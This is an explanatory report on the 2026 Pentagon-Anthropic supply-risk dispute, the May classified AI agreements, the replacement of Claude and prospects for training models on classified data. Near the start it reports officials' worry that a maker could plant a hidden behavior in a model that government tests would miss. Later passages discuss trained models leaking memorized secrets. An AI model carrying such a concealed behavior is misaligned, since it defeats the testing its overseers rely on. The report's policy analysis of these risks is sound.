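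A company can influence a model even if it can't access the installed copy, because it trains the next version. It chooses the examples, decides what the model should refuse, and could in principle plant a hidden behavior that the Pentagon's tests would miss. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it a "fundamental black box". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made the practical case for the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he opposed letting a supplier of critical technology keep control over lawful military uses, because commanders can't base plans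 on a tool whose maker might object.

Anthropic says it had no such control in practice. Its restrictions were contract terms, the Pentagon had used Claude Gov under them for about a year, and Amodei had offered to help move the military to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree. The company had passed the government's vetting for its clearance while the restrictions were in place. The argument about influence also applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI, since they train their own models. If the ability to shape a model is enough to make its maker a risk, whether a supplier is acceptable depends mainly on whether officials trust it.

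Training on classified data would make the majority's concern harder to dismiss. Anthropic's strongest evidence in California was that it can't reach the installed weights. A company that sent engineers into an accredited data center every few months to adjust the weights couldn't make that claim. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by having government staff run the training with company software that someone had reviewed line by line, but the department would need the retraining rights that the August 2025 guidance tells officials to seek. A company might also find that arrangement safer, since nobody could accuse it of tampering with a training run it hadn't controlled, though it would have to hand over more of its methods.

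Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Until the court acts, the September ruling stands, and the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 act despite losing in California.

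## May to December 2026: new contracts, secure computing and the state of the plan

After Hegseth barred Claude, the Pentagon needed other models for its classified networks, and it began looking for them long before the appeals court ruled. On February 27 he gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours, according to Scientific American. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported remarks that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made on March 17, the day O'Donnell's article appeared. Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran.

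Replacing Claude and training a model on classified data both require accredited machines, security tests and an official willing to accept the risk. The urgent work of replacing Claude may therefore have delayed the training, though this is a guess based on how approval works.

### The May 1 agreements

On May 1 the War Department announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. The morning release listed seven: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX. Breaking Defense reported that hours later the office of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief and chief technology officer, posted on X that Oracle had joined. The department's announcement now names all eight. Outlets that worked from the morning release counted seven, as in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). NTD's *Pentagon Forges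 Partnership With Leading AI Companies* (2026) gives the number as seven in its first sentence but names eight companies two paragraphs later.

Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon had signed up makers of proprietary models, open-source suppliers, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The table's categories for the other six of the eight companies are inferences.

| Companies | Likely contribution |
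|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, SpaceX | Their own closed models (ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) |
| Nvidia, Reflection AI | Models whose weights customers can download |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle | Cloud systems that run other companies' models, and perhaps some of their own |

SpaceX is on the list because it merged with xAI, the maker of Grok, earlier in 2026. It was unclear in May which products the contracts covered, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

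It was also unclear which companies could start work. Breaking Defense described all eight as approved for both levels, but DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) raised the possibility that some were still on a fast track to authorization. Pentagon spokespeople did not answer DefenseScoop's questions, though one told Breaking Defense that some companies were on contract while others were finalizing details. DefenseScoop's more cautious reading fits the approval process better, because signing an agreement doesn't authorize a service. The department gave no dates or prices.

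The agreements matter for the welder's report because they cover IL7 as well as IL6, and IL7 appears to include Top Secret data. DefenseScoop describes it that way, and NTD found an April 13 notice in which the Defense Information Systems Agency defines IL7 as "Top-Secret". The notice was a request for information from possible suppliers, so it shows how officials use the term but sets no security requirements. Martin's statement that IL6 and IL7 networks hold information only up to Secret, which would rule the report out of both, therefore appears mistaken.

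### Permission to use a model and permission to train one

In its announcement, the War Department writes that the companies will "deploy" their AI for "lawful operational use" and integrate it into classified networks, but it doesn't mention training a model on Pentagon data. Oracle (2026) similarly describes its own agreement as one to deploy its AI on classified networks "for lawful use".

A press release doesn't establish what a contract permits, and some of the contracts were unfinished that morning. The companies also promised "resources" for deployment, which might include engineers who could fine-tune a model. The Intercept found whole sections blacked out in the OpenAI amendment of February 27, so it could contain a clause on training that outsiders don't know about. But the public wording covers use, and permission to use a model probably doesn't include permission to train it.

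Officials' statements about the next step also concerned using models. Andrew Mapes, then the acting deputy to Stanley, said the department wanted to extend the unclassified GenAI.mil platform to IL6 and IL7 with more models. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting the models available to "anybody with a [Common Access Card]", the standard Pentagon identity card, including civilians and contractors as well as troops.

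That ambition is hard to combine with training on compartmented reports. More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil by May, while a model trained on the welder's report might be available to only a few dozen.

### Models the Pentagon can download

Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department". The term is used loosely, but what matters for the Pentagon's purposes is that a company publishes a model's weights under a license that lets customers run and change them, whether or not it also publishes the training data.

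Such a model could make training inside a government facility much simpler. The naval office could download the weights on an unclassified network, check that nobody had altered them, and carry them into the data center. Its own staff or any cleared contractor could then train the model. No engineer from the model's maker would need an account on the resulting system, which would remove one of the hardest questions about who sees the reports. If the office withdrew a report, it could also retrain the model without asking permission, as long as the license allowed it.

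The model's maker also has less to lose, because a company that has already published its weights doesn't need the data center to protect them from theft. The Pentagon would still have to protect whatever the model had learned. The office could keep its copy indefinitely. In a dispute like the one with Anthropic, the supplier could stop providing new versions, but an adapter trained on the submarine reports would still work with the old one.

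The risk of theft is greater, however, when the original model is public. A foreign intelligence service that stole an adapter for a closed model would also need the company's secret weights to use it. With a public model, the service can download the original and needs to steal only the adapter to have a working copy of the trained model. At the earlier rate of one megabit a second, stealing the adapter takes under two hours, compared with more than 18 days for the full weights. The service could also practice on the public weights beforehand to learn which kinds of question tend to draw out memorized text.

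Fewer models were also available to download in May than the list of companies suggests. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024, and it raised $2 billion in 2025, but SiliconANGLE noted that it had not yet announced a commercial product. Nvidia had already released a series of language models that combine the usual Transformer design with Mamba, a design that needs less memory. This is useful where every additional server has to pass a security review.

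Michael gave diversity of supply as the reason for including open models. The case for using them in training is an inference from how they work. Using them this way would differ from the plan O'Donnell described, in which the AI companies would do the training themselves.

### The replacement of Claude

In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth's six-month period ended in late August. On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved off Anthropic, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He said the systems run through Palantir, including Maven, had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

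Michael didn't explain what the 90 percent measured. If it counted systems, the remaining 10 percent might include the largest ones, and if it counted users, a few specialized programs that were hard to move might have had little effect on the figure. It may also have left out the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon and was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring despite the ban. Michael had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May, which suggests he considered it separate from the replacement of Claude.

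His end-of-September date was only a forecast and doesn't show that the work was finished. It was already about a month later than Hegseth's original deadline. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court upheld the designation on September 25, which removed one possible reason to stop.

Accounts of what users thought of the change also differ. In May, Federal News Network wrote that many people across the government considered Anthropic's tools better than its competitors' and that military users had been slow to give them up. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than either. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI and xAI had released new models in between. But Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest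 in describing the switch as an improvement, and he offered no test results.

The replacement of Claude is the best available guide to how long it takes to change models on classified networks. When Michael gave his estimate, 195 days after Hegseth's order, a tenth of the work remained. As far as is publicly known, Claude had not been trained on the files it processed there. The agencies kept their files, search indexes and permissions, but had to connect them to a different model and test its answers.

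If the Pentagon had trained Claude on classified reports before the switch, it would have lost more, because none of that training would have carried over to ChatGPT or Grok. Analysts who relied on a model trained on ten years of ship maintenance reports would have had to work without one until a replacement was ready.

### Training several models at once

Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because the leading company changes "every month", or perhaps every week. With several models, the Pentagon can move work to whichever is best. Switching takes fairly little work when the models only read classified data and aren't trained on it, since they can all use the same search index.

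A trained model isn't interchangeable in this way. Imagine that the Pentagon wanted four companies' models, each in a version for every one of ten compartments, and that each company released four new models a year. The number of adapters would be

4 companies × 4 releases × 10 compartments = 160 a year

Training the adapters would take much less time than testing them. At 100 million tokens per compartment, each adapter would take about 28 GPU-hours on the earlier estimate, and all 160 would take about three days on 64 GPUs. If one team needed two weeks to check an adapter for accuracy and memorized secrets, checking all of them would take 320 weeks, or the full-time work of more than six teams for a year. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation would work with real ones.

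Every company's model could use the same training set, so adding companies wouldn't multiply the cost of preparing data. Staff could also compare the models directly by testing them on the same held-out questions. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that access to several models helps users learn, because they can compare the answers, accuracy and speed. She was talking about models that people use without training them. A comparison of models trained on classified data would be fair only if each had learned from the same reports.

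Several trained models would also give a secret several ways to escape. Suppose each of four models had a 5 percent chance of revealing the sonar figure to the wrong person during a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19 percent

Agreement between the models would make the leak worse. A radar analyst who got "twelve knots" from one model couldn't tell whether the figure was real or invented. If three models from different companies gave the same figure, the analyst would have good reason to believe it, because invented figures would probably differ.

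It would be cheaper to train one model for the few jobs where training clearly beats retrieval, and have the other models keep retrieving files as they do now. An open model might suit those jobs, since the office could keep it as the commercial models changed. But it would fall behind them in general ability, and eventually a newer model with a good search system would outperform it even on naval reports.

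Some staff have more pressing needs than better models. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer did the work of four hours on government systems, and that GenAI.mil couldn't access the official's email. This twelvefold difference is one person's estimate for unclassified work, and most of it seems to come from the software around the model. Training on classified data would not improve that software, and the engineers doing that training might accomplish more by connecting the existing models to the tools people use.

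### Accredited computing for rent

Companies also announced new places to run AI on classified data. On June 30, Amazon launched a Secret cloud for contractors' own classified work (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). The same day, it offered American intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits toward its cloud services.

A cloud for contractors could help an AI company, which might otherwise have to build and accredit its own machines before working with Secret files. Its engineers could prepare training software there and, if the contract gave them access, try it on real Secret reports. The naval office's 99 Secret reports could in principle go on such a system, but the welder's could not.

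The credits are large compared with the cost of a training run. At a hypothetical price of $10 per GPU-hour, training the earlier example model, with 100 billion weights, on a billion tokens would cost about $4,200, so $1 billion would pay for about 240,000 such runs. Credits can lower the price of computing, but checking the markings on a million reports would still take years of work.

CoreWeave and Leidos followed on July 30 with their plan to run CoreWeave's cloud in SCIF-accredited data centers. Leidos handles the work that a commercial cloud company can't easily do, which Constantin lists as accreditation, secure architecture, cyber operations and fitting the system to agencies' missions. The intended customers are the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon.

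CoreWeave's service matches what O'Donnell's sources described more closely than Amazon's does. CoreWeave rents high-end GPUs to the biggest AI companies, so its equipment should be able to train models as well as run them, and a SCIF could hold the welder's report if officials approved the system for the report's compartment. Constantin also gives a commercial motive, since CoreWeave depends heavily on a handful of giant customers and would like others. Neither service has a known connection with the training plan.

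It is unclear how many GPUs either company will set aside for classified work. Sixty-four would be plenty for a modest project, but a larger one would need more. Training a model with ten times as many weights on a hundred times as much text would take about 417,000 GPU-hours. The model would need at least 200 GPUs of the same kind to fit in memory, and even if 64 could hold it, training would take about nine months. On 2,560 GPUs, as many chips as Los Alamos's Venado has, it would take about a week.

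Constantin's summary is that "the constraint is not chips but clearance". This fits the arithmetic for small projects and the Pentagon's experience over the summer, when companies with finished models still needed months to get them into use. An accredited building helps with only part of the clearance problem.

### Where the plan stood in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, there is no known public confirmation that the Pentagon has held the unclassified trials O'Donnell's source described, or that it has approved or begun training on classified data. There is also no known announcement that it has dropped the idea.

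The reference to "military-tuned" models in Vincent's September article doesn't show that any were trained on classified data, although the phrase sounds like the military versions in O'Donnell's report. These models are the products on GenAI.mil, and Tucker describes them as approved for unclassified work. Tuning a model for military use doesn't require classified data. The network these models run on is, if anything, evidence against classified training, because officials would probably have had to treat the weights of a model trained on Secret reports as Secret and keep them off an IL5 system.

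In October the Pentagon ordered a trial of using AI to classify documents, but that is no better as evidence. Lawrence reports that the memo blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction", and better labels would be useful even if nobody ever trained a model on the files.

Silence is weak evidence about a secret project. Suppose someone thought in March that there was a 30 percent chance of classified training starting by December, and that if it did start, the news would have a 20 percent chance of getting out. After hearing nothing, that person should lower the estimate only slightly:

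(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26 percent

The starting figures are guesses. If the chance of a leak were much higher, say 80 percent, the same silence would lower the estimate to about 8 percent. The real chance of a leak is probably between the two figures, because many people would have to know about the training, but nearly all of them would have signed nondisclosure agreements.

The timing doesn't suggest the plan has failed. OpenAI's launch on GenAI.mil came 203 days after it was announced. If the Pentagon had begun the unclassified trials on the day of O'Donnell's report, finished them in three months, and then needed another 203 days, approval would have come in early January 2027. Classified training could easily take longer to approve than an unclassified chatbot, and the Pentagon was also busy replacing Claude through September.

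A contract notice for a training environment, or a security guide that covers trained weights, would be better evidence than another announcement about deploying models. Congress could also fund or restrict the training through the annual defense authorization and spending bills, but those bills can have classified annexes, so any funding might not appear in the public text.
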